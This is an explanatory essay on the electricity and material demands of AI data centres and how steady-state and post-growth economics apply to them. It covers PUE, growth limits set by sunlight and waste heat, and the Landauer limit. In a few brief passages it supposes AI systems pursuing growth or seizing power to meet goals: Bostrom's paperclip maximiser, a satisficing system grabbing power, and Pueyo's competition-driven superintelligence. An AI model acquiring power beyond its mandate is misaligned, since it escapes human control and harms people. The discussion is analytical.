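# AI compute and data centres in a low-energy or declining-resource future

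## What AI compute uses, and what a low-energy future means

The artificial intelligence (AI) models behind chatbots, coding assistants and image generators run on specialised chips in large buildings called data centres, which draw electricity day and night. The industry uses "compute" to mean both the arithmetic, counted in operations, and the hardware that does it. Companies are adding compute quickly. In an April 2026 report, the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that collects and models energy statistics, estimated that data centres worldwide used 17% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024. It put the increase at 50% for AI-focused data centres, which are built mainly around AI chips.

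Several schools of economics hold that growth in the use of energy and materials has to stop. Steady-state economists, following Herman Daly, want to keep population and the stock of goods roughly constant, with a flow of energy and materials small enough to last. They call this flow, from nature through the economy and back out as waste, throughput. Post-growth economics, which includes both steady-state economics and degrowth, rejects rising GDP (gross domestic product, the value of what an economy produces in a year) as a goal for rich countries. Other writers expect supplies to shrink whether or not people choose to use less. Whether growing AI can fit any of these futures depends first on how much energy and material it uses.

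### From a request to the power station

When someone types a hundred-word message to a free chatbot, their phone or laptop does almost none of the computing. It sends the message over the internet to a data centre, where a server passes it to one or more graphics processing units (GPUs). These chips do huge numbers of simple calculations at once, which makes them much better suited to AI models than a laptop's general-purpose processor. The model is stored in the data centre as billions of numbers, and the GPUs use them to work out a reply, which takes roughly 100 trillion calculations. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026), an overview from the research group Epoch AI, puts the energy at about 0.6 watt-hours. That figure includes a share of the energy used to develop the model, and is less than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds.

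Running a finished model to answer requests is called inference. Before that, engineers train the model by putting vast amounts of text or images through it and adjusting its numbers until its outputs are good enough. According to the IEA's *Energy and AI* (2025), OpenAI trained GPT-4 on 25,000 GPUs for about 14 weeks. Ostrovsky points out that AI companies use many times as much compute on experiments, dead ends and unreleased models as on final training runs.

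The chips are also only part of the load. GPT-4's GPUs had a combined rating of around 10 megawatts (MW), while all the equipment behind the training run came to about 22 MW. Epoch AI, whose method the IEA describes, gets the second figure by multiplying the GPUs' power by 2.03 to cover the other processors, memory and networking in the servers, then by 1.09 to cover cooling and everything else in the building. By this estimate, the GPUs take about 45% of the electricity, the rest of the computing equipment 47%, and cooling and other overheads 8%. Ostrovsky also says less than half of the power goes to the chips, but gives cooling "a significant share of the rest", whereas Epoch AI's multipliers suggest a fairly small one.

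Nearly all the electricity a chip uses becomes heat, which the data centre must remove. In modern AI data centres, liquid coolant flows through metal plates against the hardware, absorbs the heat and transfers it to a stream of water, which releases it outdoors. Cooling is getting harder as racks draw more power. The IEA estimates that by 2027 a single rack of AI servers, about the size of a large refrigerator, could draw as much power at its peak as 65 households.

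Engineers measure this overhead with power usage effectiveness (PUE):

PUE = total electricity use of the data centre ÷ electricity that reaches its computing equipment

A perfect power usage effectiveness (PUE) is 1, meaning that all of a data centre's electricity goes to its computers. The big technology companies' largest sites, known as hyperscale data centres, have a PUE just under 1.15, so each kilowatt-hour of computing needs about another 0.15 for cooling, lighting and other overheads. Small data centres that businesses run for themselves can have a PUE of around 2, according to the IEA. PUE is useful, but it doesn't measure how efficiently the computers use their electricity. A modern idle server still draws around 35% of its rated power, all of which counts as electricity for computing, so an operator could leave half the machines idle and still report an excellent PUE.

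A conventional data centre draws 10 to 25 MW from the grid. An AI-focused one can draw 100 MW or more, which over a year is as much electricity as about 100,000 households use. The IEA also describes repeated swings in load of more than half of a site's rated server capacity within a second, which is why operators are installing batteries. Where the wait for a grid connection is long, some developers in the United States are building their own gas-fired generators on site.

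Fossil fuels still supplied more than half of the world's electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Demand for all fuels and technologies grew in 2025*. Ostrovsky estimates that about 65% of the energy data centres use in 2026 is non-renewable, up from 60% in 2020, and attributes the rise to new gas turbines.

### How much it comes to

People discussing AI and energy often confuse units of power with units of energy. A gigawatt (GW, a thousand megawatts) measures power, the rate at which something uses electricity or the most that a plant can supply. A terawatt-hour (TWh) measures energy, the amount used over a period. One gigawatt running continuously for a year amounts to 8.76 TWh. For GPT-4, 22 MW over 14 weeks, at an average of 84% of full load, gives the IEA's figure of roughly 42 gigawatt-hours, or 0.042 TWh. The yearly energy use of a "5 GW data centre" therefore can't be worked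 out without knowing how full the building is and how hard its machines work.

The IEA estimates that data centres used about 485 TWh of electricity in 2025, an average draw of 55 GW.

World energy totals usually come in exajoules (EJ), and one exajoule is about 278 TWh. So 485 TWh is 1.7 EJ.

The world consumed 28,600 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth accelerates as markets navigate energy price shocks* (2026). Data centres used 1.7% of that, though the IEA's *Artificial intelligence* topic page gives 1.5% for the same year. The share depends on which total is used. The think tank Ember has a widely quoted figure of 31,779 TWh for world demand in 2025, but van der Leun (2026) notes in *World electricity supply and demand* that this is really generation, the amount power stations produced. Dividing by generation lowers the share to 1.5%.

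Most of the energy people use comes from fuels burned directly, such as petrol, diesel, gas for heating and coal for steel. Electricity made up 21.6% of final energy, the total delivered to users, in 2024, according to IEA data that van der Leun cites. (NEI Magazine, reporting on the IEA's *World Energy Outlook 2025*, gives 21%.) The world's data centres use 1.7% of that electricity, so they account for about 0.4% of final energy (1.7% of 21.6% is 0.37%).

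Final energy excludes the losses at power stations and refineries. Coal and gas plants lose a good part of the heat in their fuel, so supplying data centres with 1.7 EJ of electricity can take a good deal more energy in fuel. Data centres' use is still small next to world energy demand, which is counted before those losses and which, according to the IEA, grew by 8 EJ in 2025, more than four times what data centres used.

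AI accounts for only part of the 485 TWh, because the same buildings also handle video streaming, web hosting, company databases and payments. Nobody has a good count of AI's portion, because operators often cannot see what their customers are running. The usual proxy is the electricity used by accelerated servers, the ones with GPUs or similar chips, which the IEA puts at 15% of data-centre demand in 2024. This misses some inference that runs on ordinary servers and includes some scientific computing unrelated to AI. Fifteen percent of the 2024 total of 415 TWh is an average of about 7 GW, whereas Ostrovsky puts AI's draw at "tens of gigawatts" by the middle of 2026. Fast growth explains some of the gap, and so does the fact that the 15% appears to cover the servers without their cooling, but the gap still looks large. The 485 TWh is also a modelled estimate, since very few governments require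 data centres to report their electricity use.

If all the electricity that data centres used in 2025 had gone to short chatbot messages at 0.6 watt-hours each, it would have powered about 270 messages a day for every person on Earth. People send far fewer than that, so most of the electricity must go to non-AI work, training, and AI tasks that use much more energy than a short chat. The IEA estimates that generating video, long "reasoning" before an answer, and agents that carry out tasks on their own can take hundreds or thousands of times more energy per query than simple text.

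### Using less by choice and having less

In a low-energy future, people choose to reduce total energy use while still meeting everyone's needs. In a declining-resource future, the supply of energy or materials shrinks whether or not anyone wants it to. World energy use might fall by the same amount in both, but the effects on a data centre would be very different. A society that chooses to use less can debate how to divide its energy while its factories, grids and trade still work. In a declining-resource future, who gets energy and materials depends largely on price and physical access, and otherwise on politics.

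The gas crisis of 2026 was a small, temporary case of the forced kind. War in the Middle East stopped shipments of liquefied natural gas through the Strait of Hormuz, which cut the world's supply of that fuel by nearly 20%. Bangladesh and Pakistan, which depend on imports and cannot easily pay more, cut their electricity use through conservation measures. In the United States, the average wholesale price of electricity hardly changed. The IEA still expected world electricity demand to rise by 3.6% that year. A few months of missing gas is a poor model for decades of decline, but the crisis shows how unevenly a shortage can affect countries.

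The world is not heading for either future under governments' stated policies. The IEA's *Stepping up the pace of change?* projects that final energy use will grow by 1% a year to 2035 under those policies, whereas a low-energy future would require it to fall.

Most governments hope to avoid the choice through decoupling, which means breaking the link between economic output and energy use. It comes in two strengths. With relative decoupling, energy use grows more slowly than output. With absolute decoupling, energy use falls while output keeps growing. The arithmetic is simple, because energy use equals output multiplied by the energy needed per unit of output (the energy intensity):

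growth in energy use ≈ growth in output − yearly fall in energy intensity

According to the IEA, world GDP grew by 3.1% in 2025 and energy intensity fell by nearly 2%, so energy demand rose by 1.3%. This was relative decoupling; absolute decoupling at the same rate of economic growth would have required intensity to fall by more than 3%. A steady-state economist can therefore accept that the efficiency gains are real and still be unimpressed, because they think throughput has to fall and it rose.

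Computing shows the same pattern in a much more extreme form. The energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, a rate the IEA calls unprecedented in energy history. Yet electricity use at AI-focused data centres rose by half in 2025. If both numbers applied to the same machines, those machines must have done at least fifteen times as much work as the year before, measured in tasks of a fixed difficulty. Some of that extra work would have happened anyway, but some happened because each task became cheaper. Economists call the share of savings lost to this added use the rebound effect, and its size is disputed.

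### Four questions in one

The question "Can AI keep growing in a world that uses less?" contains at least four questions, and people often answer one of them and believe they have answered another.

1. Is endless growth in compute physically possible?
2. Does the growth that is actually likely fit inside a low-energy budget?
3. Does that growth add to the pressure on resources now?
4. Could AI keep running if supply shrank?

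Fast growth in energy use has to end eventually. Anything that uses 0.4% of the world's final energy and doubles every year will pass 100% in eight years. Nobody expects data centres to grow that fast (the IEA projects that their total energy use will roughly double between 2025 and 2030), and this arithmetic can't be used to predict when their growth will end. Computing could also keep growing after its energy use levels off, because the energy needed per calculation may keep falling, down to a limit set by the laws of nature. Even a proof that compute cannot grow forever would be of very little use in planning for 2035.

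Whether likely growth in AI compute fits a low-energy budget depends on forecasts of data-centre demand and scenarios of how little energy a decent life requires. Both rest on assumptions that reasonable people reject. People also disagree about how big the budget should be and whether AI has a better claim on it than heating or transport. Arguments like Daly's address these questions of values, which measurement can't settle.

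Electricity statistics, measurements of models in use and life-cycle studies provide evidence of current pressure on resources. Life-cycle studies include embodied impact, meaning the energy, materials and emissions that go into hardware and buildings before they are switched on. The IEA estimates that a typical high-performance server takes more than 10 megawatt-hours to make and more than 80 to run for five years. Studies of the rebound effect are also relevant, because AI might reduce or increase energy use elsewhere in the economy. Local pressure can be high even with a world share of 0.4%, because data centres cluster. In Ireland they use around 20% of metered electricity.

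The best evidence on whether AI could survive a shrinking energy supply is what has happened to data centres in places that ran short of power. Operators spend much less on energy than on hardware, as Ostrovsky notes, so they could outbid many other users for as long as there was energy to buy and governments let them buy it. They may be more vulnerable to a shortage of hardware. If servers last about five years, as the IEA assumes, an operator with plenty of electricity but no new chips would be losing machines well within a decade, and most AI chips come from factories in Taiwan and South Korea.

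## The steady-state argument applied to computing

A data centre turns electricity into heat and, in about five years, new servers into scrap. The economist Nicholas Georgescu-Roegen thought all economic activity works this way, and in *The Entropy Law and the Economic Process* (1971) he applied the second law of thermodynamics to production. Entropy is, loosely, a measure of how far energy and matter have spread into unusable forms. Coal has low entropy. When a power station burns it to run a chip, the energy ends up as heat in lukewarm water, which might warm a nearby swimming pool but can't power the chip again.

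Herman Daly, a former student of Georgescu-Roegen, built his case for a steady-state economy on this idea. Post-growth researchers have since extended it to AI, most recently O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*. Put together from their texts, the argument has seven steps:

1. The economy is part of a finite Earth and lives on throughput.
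2. Throughput cannot grow forever, because the Earth can supply resources and absorb waste only so fast.
3. New technology delays the limits without removing them, because a growing economy spends the savings on more production.
4. In rich countries, extra throughput already does more harm than good.
5. Governments should therefore cap throughput and let efficiency follow.
6. Computing uses throughput, and its growth in practice raises the total.
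7. So compute should grow only as far as a capped supply of energy and materials allows.

Physics supports the claims about a finite Earth, but does not determine when growth has to stop. Steady-state economists also make three empirical claims: that people use efficiency savings to produce more, that extra throughput now does rich countries net harm, and that computing raises total throughput. If the evidence went against these claims, there would be no reason to cap anything soon. The call for a cap also depends on a value judgement about how much to leave for poorer people, later generations and other species.

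### How far technology can push the limits

In the Architectural League's *From a Failed-Growth Economy to a Steady-State Economy*, Daly bases his physical case on thermodynamics. By the first law, we cannot create resources from nothing or make waste vanish, and by the second, we cannot grow by recycling the same energy and matter faster and faster.

Georgescu-Roegen held that materials, like energy, disperse beyond recovery, so even an economy of constant size would eventually run down. By contrast, the ecologist Salvador Pueyo, in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), accepts that people can gather dispersed minerals again if they use enough energy, and infers that energy would be the only real constraint on a very advanced technology. With today's methods, recovering dispersed minerals would take an enormous amount of energy, which is a problem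 for computing equipment because it relies on a number of increasingly scarce elements.

In *The Limits to Growth*, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972) used a computer model linking population, food, industry, resources and pollution to estimate how much growth a finite Earth could support. They gave the modelled world 250 years' supply of resources at 1970 rates of use, but its industry collapsed well before 2100. With twice the resources, pollution caused the collapse instead. Pollution still caused it when they added nuclear power and recycling that cut the need for new materials to a quarter. When they also cut pollution per unit of output to a quarter, the population outgrew its food supply. When they doubled crop yields as well, industrial output quadrupled, which cancelled the effect of the pollution controls.

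The team introduced each technology as a single step, but chips improve continuously. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the energy efficiency of leading AI hardware doubled about every 23 months between 2016 and 2024, so a fourfold gain took less than four years. The pessimistic conclusion holds only if efficiency eventually stops rising or rises more slowly than output, because otherwise growth would never cancel the gains.

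Supporters of green growth expect prices and technology to keep economies growing despite scarce resources. When a material becomes scarce, its price rises, and people look for more of it, use less or switch to something else. Several rich countries have cut their energy use and carbon emissions while their economies grew, and moving factories abroad explains only part of the decline. Energy use is also a crude measure of harm, because a data centre that runs on solar power does far less damage to the climate than one that runs on gas. On this view, an economy with clean enough energy could keep expanding its computing for a very long time.

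O'Neill and colleagues respond by citing a 2020 systematic review by Haberl and colleagues to show how closely energy and material use follow economic activity. World totals fit their argument for now, since energy demand rose again in 2025 despite better efficiency. This is evidence that absolute decoupling has not happened globally, but not that it is impossible.

Part of the disagreement is about what to sustain. Daly (2002), in *Sustainable Development*, distinguishes two definitions. The first is based on utility and requires that future people be at least as well off, while the second is based on throughput and requires that nature still be able to supply the same physical flow. Daly rejects the utility definition. Someone who believes that knowledge and machines can make up for lost resources will usually accept it, and could reach the opposite conclusion about the same forest, mine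 and data centre.

Steady-state and green-growth economists are closer on what to do first. Daly (2018), in *Envisioning a successful steady-state economy*, would begin by capping or taxing fossil fuels, and many green-growth economists would support that. They disagree about what should happen once the energy is clean, because Daly thinks there can be too much green growth as well. Ecomodernists are even further from his position. In *An Ecomodernist Manifesto* (2015), Asafu-Adjaye and colleagues argued that people should use plentiful modern energy, dense cities and intensive farming to live on less land and leave more of it wild. A nuclear-powered data centre fits that proposal well. Daly also wants people to leave a large part of the ecosystem alone, but he doesn't believe a growing economy would do so.

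### Growth and development

*A Steady-State Economy* (Daly, 2008), a paper for Britain's Sustainable Development Commission, defines growth as "more of the same stuff" and development as "the same amount of better stuff". Daly compares throughput to food. An economy that grows pushes more food through a bigger gut, whereas one that develops eats better food and digests it more thoroughly. GDP adds the two together, so a rise in GDP could come from either.

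A rise in compute could be either as well:

energy used = operations ÷ operations per joule

If operations and operations per joule both double, energy use stays flat and the change is development in Daly's sense. If operations rise faster than efficiency, the excess is growth. O'Neill and colleagues estimate that the total computing power of installed Nvidia chips doubled every 9.8 months between 2019 and 2024, or rose by about 134% a year. Efficiency doubled every 22.7 months, or rose by about 44% a year. Together, these rates imply that energy use grew by about 62% a year. This estimate is rough because it applies the efficiency of the best new chips to all installed chips, but it is fairly close to the IEA's figure of 50% for AI-focused data centres in 2025. Measured in doublings, a little over two-fifths of the expansion in computing power was development and the rest was growth.

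AI could keep advancing even if its energy use stopped growing. With constant energy use, better chips alone would have allowed 44% more operations each year. Better models add much more, since the energy needed for a given AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year. In the equilibrium described by Meadows and colleagues, only population and capital have to stay constant. Activities that need little in the way of irreplaceable resources and do little environmental damage could grow indefinitely, including education, art and basic research. AI that did more research every year on the same electricity might qualify, as long as its hardware also met these conditions.

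Flat energy use can be misleading when it comes to hardware. Daly points out that a fleet of 1,000 cars needs 100 replacements a year if each car lasts ten years, but only 50 if each lasts twenty, so doubling the cars' life provides the same transport with half the throughput. This works less well for servers. The IEA estimates that a high-performance server takes over 10 megawatt-hours to make and about 16 a year to run. A replacement that did the same work on half the electricity would save 8 megawatt-hours a year and recover the energy used to make it in about 15 months. Replacing servers early can therefore save energy, but it uses more metals. The energy saving also disappears if the operator gives the new server twice as much work.

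Daly doubted whether an economy could keep growing on quality alone, and used information technology as his example. He thought people should push the idea as far as it would go, but noted that the industry has a substantial physical base, including toxic metals. He also argued that the poor need food on the plate rather than ten thousand recipes on the internet, and that people who earn their living from information spend most of their income on cars, houses and trips. The remark about recipes is partly out of date, because AI can now do much more for a poor person than supply them. The point about spending still holds, because even if an AI company ran entirely on solar power, its staff would still spend their income on things like flights.

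Daly treated knowledge differently from physical resources because sharing it costs nothing and leaves the giver with as much as before. He wanted fewer and shorter patents for that reason. A trained model is partly knowledge. Once one company has trained it, anyone with a copy can use it without repeating the training, so by Daly's logic ten companies that each train a similar model in secret waste most of the energy. But each request to a model takes up chips and power that nobody else can use at that moment.

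Daly (1974), in *Steady-State Economics versus Growthmania*, criticised economists for treating wants as absolute and scarcity as relative, when at the margin wants are more often relative and scarcity absolute. A relative want is a desire to have more than other people, and growth cannot satisfy everyone's at once. Much of the demand for compute looks like this. A company that doubles its training budget because its rival did may end up with the same ranking and twice the electricity bill. A cap that held all companies back equally would hurt them less than it seems, but it could hurt patients and scientists considerably, because a better model benefits them in absolute terms, whoever makes it.

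### What a cap would do to AI

Daly's preferred policy is cap-auction-trade. A government limits how much of a basic resource, such as coal or gas, can be extracted each year. It auctions permits for that amount and lets the buyers trade them. Extraction is easier to control than pollution because it happens in fewer places. The cap raises the price of the resource, which rewards anyone who can do the same job with less. The government uses the auction revenue to cut income taxes, mainly for the poor.

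Daly wants to limit resource use before improving efficiency, an order he calls "frugality first". If efficiency comes first, the rebound effect can cancel some of the saving or, in the extreme case known as the Jevons paradox, all of it. Under a cap, a more efficient chip frees up energy for someone else but cannot raise total energy use. Daly accepts resource taxes as a simpler second choice and says both would work, but for AI the difference could be large. A tax only makes energy more expensive, so if AI became valuable enough, its users would pay the tax and keep using more energy.

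Data centres could also keep growing under a cap by taking energy from other users. At 10 cents a kilowatt-hour, the electricity for a short chatbot message costs about 0.006 cents. Doubling the price would barely affect a chatbot company, but a family with electric heating would see the difference on their first bill. A cap on total throughput limits how much energy is available but leaves the market to allocate it. Daly addresses the unfairness by redistributing income, with a minimum and a maximum. O'Neill and colleagues would also act on AI directly, by restricting the energy data centres use or by setting "compute budgets".

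The strongest practical objection to the steady-state argument is that AI uses too small a share of energy to matter. Data centres use about 0.4% of the world's final energy, and AI accounts for only part of that. Shutting down every data centre would offset a few months of growth in world energy demand, but it would also end banking, video calls and most of the internet. Heating, transport and steel use far more energy, and if AI helped cut their use by even 1%, it would save more than data centres consume.

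AI's small share of energy use seems a good reason not to begin with AI. It counts against special limits on compute, but it doesn't weaken the case for a general cap, which would cover steelworks and chatbots alike and would barely restrict an industry that used little energy. The argument is weaker because the share may not stay small, given how fast AI's energy use is growing, and because it leaves out any effect AI has on the size of the rest of the economy.

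Users could also avoid a cap in a single country by turning to data centres abroad, which can answer a query in a fraction of a second. Daly admits that a steady-state economy could not survive free trade, because foreign firms that ignored environmental costs would undercut its own. He proposes a compensating tariff, which customs officers could collect on a shipload of steel but which would be hard to apply to answers from a foreign data centre.

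### The economic alignment problem

In AI research, the "alignment problem" is the difficulty of getting AI systems to act on human intentions and values. O'Neill and colleagues argue that an economic alignment problem underlies it. An economy that pursues endless growth is misaligned with human wellbeing and a healthy environment, they say, so the AI its companies build will probably be misaligned too. They worry most about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do almost any intellectual task a person can.

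O'Neill and colleagues' environmental concern is mainly about what AI might do to the whole economy. Some economists expect AI to add a few percent to GDP over a decade, while some AI researchers expect it to replace human labour, speed up its own development and cause explosive growth. O'Neill and colleagues attribute much of this gap to whether the forecaster expects AGI. They think explosive growth would outweigh any gains in efficiency. They also cite a review in which over 80% of studies portrayed AI's environmental effects as positive, but object that most of those studies looked at particular uses, such as solving one environmental problem, and ignored AI's effects on the wider system.

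The weak point in their argument is the claim that in a growth economy "we would be training the AI to pursue exponential growth as a goal". No company trains its models to maximise GDP, and they don't explain how a model would acquire that goal.

Pueyo offers a mechanism, in a thought experiment about superintelligence (AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything) in a free-market economy where governments hardly interfere. He assumes that programmers have solved the technical alignment problem. Firms grow mainly out of the earnings they keep, so competition favours those that keep the most. Added up across the economy, these retained earnings are:

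RE = F(R, L, K) − wL − (i + δ)K − g

Here F is output, which depends on natural resources R, labour L, capital K and the state of the environment. Firms subtract wages w, payments to owners and lenders i, depreciation of equipment δ, and taxes g. If competition and very advanced technology act on every term, wages fall to the minimum workers need to survive and work, or to nothing if machines are cheaper. Firms that pay dividends lose out to firms that don't, so payments to owners are driven down too. Production continues with firms as almost the only customers, and it serves no purpose. Firms become extremely efficient in their use of resources, but they reinvest every saving in expansion, and this extreme rebound effect wrecks ecosystems anyway.

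In Pueyo's scenario, competition selects for machines that pursue growth, even though nobody programs them to do so. The result depends heavily on his starting assumptions, which remove nearly all political and technical constraints, and he acknowledges that the consequences of superintelligence are hard to predict. It is also hard to see why investors would keep funding firms that never paid them. A weaker version of the argument is still plausible without superintelligence, because a company that limits its own compute while its rivals expand may not survive for long. Pueyo finds some hope in the possibility that the rich owners would lose as well, which would give them a reason to support degrowth.

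O'Neill and colleagues mainly propose replacing optimising with satisficing, which means meeting several separate needs well enough without pushing any one to an extreme. They recall Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI whose only aim is to make paperclips, and which turns everything, including people, into paperclips. An AI told to secure enough of many things seems less likely to do that, but there is no guarantee, because a system that had to keep a dozen thresholds met at all times might seize a great deal of power to be sure of meeting them.

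O'Neill and colleagues take their thresholds from the Doughnut, a diagram by the economist Kate Raworth. Its inner ring marks the minimum for social needs such as health, education and work, and its outer ring marks the environmental maximum. A good economy stays between the two. O'Neill and colleagues sketch a future in which AI improves health, education, energy access and connectivity and eases the pressure from land conversion and nutrient pollution, but worsens employment, equality, social cohesion, water use and climate change. The sketch is hypothetical and nobody has modelled it, but they suggest that two existing ecological economic models, EUROGREEN and COMPASS, could be used to do so. An advantage of the Doughnut over GDP is that a gain in one area does not hide a loss in another.

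They also prefer "tool AI", specialised systems that people use on particular problems, to "agentic AI", which makes decisions and acts for people. They borrow from Ivan Illich, who distinguished convivial tools, which their users control, from industrial ones that make people dependent. Their example of a good tool is AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins. Their reasons are human autonomy and safety, but energy use is another reason to prefer tools, because an agent can use far more energy per request than a simple text reply does. The distinction is blurry in practice, since a model that writes code becomes an agent when somebody lets it run the code and try again.

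The rest of their programme covers ownership and work. They want governments to manage AI as a global commons and to consider turning the main AI laboratories into non-profits, or replacing them with an international body like CERN, the European physics laboratory. OpenAI began as a non-profit, so changing the legal form may not be enough. They compared 417 occupations and found that the jobs most exposed to automation tended to be the less satisfying ones in 2013, but that this pattern had weakened or even reversed by 2023. This is one reason they favour a job guarantee over a basic income, which they fear would leave people with money and nothing to do.

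O'Neill and colleagues present all this as an alternative to accelerationism, the view that speeding up technology and capitalism will solve the problems they cause. They describe accelerationism as blind faith in markets, but its supporters do give reasons for it. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argued that growth has raised living standards everywhere it has happened, that societies without it end up fighting over a fixed amount of wealth, and that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. He also expected more intelligence to help people find more energy and cleaner ways to use it, and that energy to power more intelligence in turn.

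The loop between intelligence and energy cannot run forever on a finite planet, but it could run long enough to matter to everyone alive. The harder problem for steady-state economists is how to share an economy that doesn't grow. Daly concedes that without growth the only answer to poverty is redistribution, and as a first step he suggests limiting the highest incomes to a hundred times the lowest. No large country has come close to agreeing to a limit like that. Accelerationists also assume a political success they haven't had, and they rarely say what would make a richer economy use its cleaner technology to consume less.

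O'Neill and colleagues imagine that AGI might one day make it possible to allocate resources by need instead of price, with citizens voting on the options it produced. Daly, by contrast, wanted markets to allocate resources within a fixed limit, and thought that managing everything would be hopelessly complicated. An economy planned by AGI might also need a great deal of compute, but O'Neill and colleagues do not estimate how much.

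### Computing within Limits

A small research community has been working on the practical side since 2015 through an annual workshop called Computing within Limits, or LIMITS. Its principles are to question endless growth, plan for scarcity, and reduce the energy and materials that computing needs, with the whole world and the long term in view. Nylund, Husom and Prillard (2026) reviewed 160 LIMITS papers from 2015 to 2025 in *Overview over the first decade of LIMITS*. They searched the papers for terms linked to each principle, and one of them read and classified each paper.

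No paper in 2019 used the language of degrowth or post-growth, and only 7% did in 2020, but 50% did in 2024 and 57% in 2025. About 60% of all the papers mentioned efficiency, while only about 20% also mentioned the rebound effect or the Jevons paradox, which is surprisingly low for a group that formed partly out of doubts about efficiency. These figures are based on word counts, so they may include papers that used a term once in passing and miss papers that made the same point in other words.

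Most authors in this field are from the United States and, increasingly, Europe. Only four of the twenty countries with the most papers are outside the rich West, and none of those four has contributed recently, even though people in poorer countries have far more experience of computing with unreliable power. Just under a third of the papers propose solutions, and many of these are guidelines or frameworks. Nylund and colleagues found relatively little working hardware or software, much of it for solar-powered infrastructure or the reuse of old devices. They suggest that this may be deliberate, since living within limits can mean building less technology. But it leaves few working systems that could show how much computing, let alone AI, a capped economy could support.

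## Physical limits on energy growth and on efficient computing

Daly's argument requires throughput to stop growing at some point, but it doesn't depend on when. *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth* (Nachtrieb and Smith, 2026) estimates how long energy use could grow at a steady rate before reaching a limit that no technology can move, such as the amount of sunlight that hits the Earth. If AI pushes growth to 15% a year, the estimate is about one human lifetime. The method is sound and simple enough to check by hand, but the one-lifetime estimate doesn't hold up because it applies the growth rate of data centres to all the world's energy use.

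### How long growth can last

Suppose energy use starts at D₀ and grows at a steady rate r. After t years it is:

D = D₀ × e^(rt)

To find out when it reaches some limit M, set D equal to M and solve for t:

t = ln(M ÷ D₀) ÷ r = k ÷ r

So k is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the limit to current energy use. Because k is a logarithm, even enormous resources add surprisingly little time. Doubling the limit adds only 0.69 to k, which allows energy use to double once more, and at 15% growth a year that takes less than five years.

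For sunlight, M is the total that falls on the Earth's disc, about 5.5 million EJ a year. Nachtrieb and Smith put world energy use at 633 EJ a year, so the ratio is about 8,650 and k is 9.1. Energy use would reach the limit in roughly 900 years if it grew by 1% a year, and in about 60 years if it grew by 15%. This limit is very generous, since it assumes perfect solar panels and leaves no light for forests or crops. If people could use only 1% of the sunlight, k would fall to 4.5 and growth of 15% a year would reach the limit in 30 years.

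Waste heat sets a different limit. Almost all the energy people use ends up as heat. A solar panel mostly diverts energy that would have warmed the ground anyway, but fossil fuels, nuclear fission and fusion add heat that wasn't part of the Earth's balance with the Sun. The planet can only get rid of the extra by warming up and radiating more. Radiated power rises with the fourth power of absolute temperature, so if the Earth absorbs P from the Sun and warms from T₀ to T₂, the room for human heat is:

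M = P × [(T₂ ÷ T₀)⁴ − 1]

The Earth absorbs about 70% of the sunlight that reaches it, so P is about 3.8 million EJ a year. Nachtrieb and Smith set T₂ at 373 kelvin (K), the boiling point of water, and get a k of 10.0, or 67 years of growth at 15% a year.

Boiling is an odd choice of limit, because people would die out before the Earth got that hot. The starting temperature is also too low. The formula gives k = 10.0 only if T₀ is about 255 K (−18 °C), roughly how cold the Earth's surface would be without greenhouse gases. Starting from the actual average of about 288 K lowers k to 9.3. Setting the limit at 2 °C of warming lowers it to 5.1, and growth of 15% would reach that limit in 34 years, while growth of 3% would take about 170. These last figures are rough, because the formula ignores feedbacks such as melting ice. Present energy use is far below this limit. Even if all 633 EJ were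 new heat, it would warm the planet by only about 0.01 °C.

Waste heat matters most for fusion, which people often describe as limitless. Nachtrieb and Smith calculate that the deuterium in seawater holds more than 20 million times as much energy as all the remaining coal, oil, gas and uranium, but that 15% annual growth in energy use would exhaust it in about 147 years. They also simulated a future in which fusion and solar power keep up with demand until the deuterium runs out in 2200. According to their own waste-heat formula, the planet would have passed the boiling point of water more than half a century earlier.

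### Correcting the starting point

The 15% comes from data centres, whose electricity use grew at about that rate over five years. Nachtrieb and Smith call this AI's electricity use and give it as 1.5% of the world total in 2024, but that is the share for all data centres. They then calculate the time to each limit by growing the whole 633 EJ at 15%, which assumes that the energy used by steelworks, cars and boilers grows as fast as the electricity used by data centres.

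A fairer test starts from the 1.7 EJ that data centres used in 2025. Their energy use could grow by a factor of 3.2 million before it matched the sunlight reaching Earth, so k is 15.0 and they would reach that limit in 100 years. The rest of the economy barely changes this result because, at 2% growth, it would use less than 5,000 EJ a year by then, about a thousandth of the limit.

| What grows | Starting energy use | Growth rate (r) | Years to the sunlight limit |
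|---|---|---|---|
| All world energy | 633 EJ | 1% | about 900 |
| All world energy | 633 EJ | 2.1%, the average from 1964 to 2024 | about 420 |
| All world energy | 633 EJ | 15% | about 60 |
| All data centres | 1.7 EJ | 15% | about 100 |

A starting point 370 times smaller delays reaching the sunlight limit by only 40 years. The growth rate matters far more, so the correction offers little reassurance if rapid growth lasts. Servers with AI chips used about 0.2 EJ in 2024. If their energy use grew by 50% every year, as that of AI-focused data centres did in 2025, it would reach the limit in about 42 years.

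But there is little reason to expect growth of 15% a year to last a century. It would multiply data centres' energy use by more than three million. After 40 years they would use as much energy as the whole world does now, and somebody would have to build and pay for the power stations to supply them. Nachtrieb and Smith themselves list several things that might slow AI down first, including more expensive electricity, better efficiency and a shortage of text to train on. The IEA projects that data centres will double their energy use between 2025 and 2030, which implies growth of roughly 15% a year, but only for five years.

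The paper shows that steady growth in energy use must eventually end, however slow it is, and that at rates most economists consider normal it would end within centuries. The calculation is not a forecast, and any limits that matter by 2030 will be things like grid connections, chip supply and money.

### The least energy a computation can use

Growth in computing would put less pressure on energy if each joule could do more of it. There is a limit here too, which the physicist Rolf Landauer identified in 1961. A bit is always something physical with two possible states, such as a tiny store of charge that is either full or empty. Erasing it means forcing it into one known state, whatever it held before. Two possibilities become one, so the bit's entropy falls. By the second law of thermodynamics, entropy must rise by at least as much somewhere else, and it does so as heat in the surroundings.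 The minimum is:

energy to erase one bit = k_B × T × ln 2

Here T is the absolute temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin (unrelated to the k above). At room temperature this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Cooling the chip lowers T but doesn't reduce total energy use, because even a perfect refrigerator would use as much energy as the chip saved.

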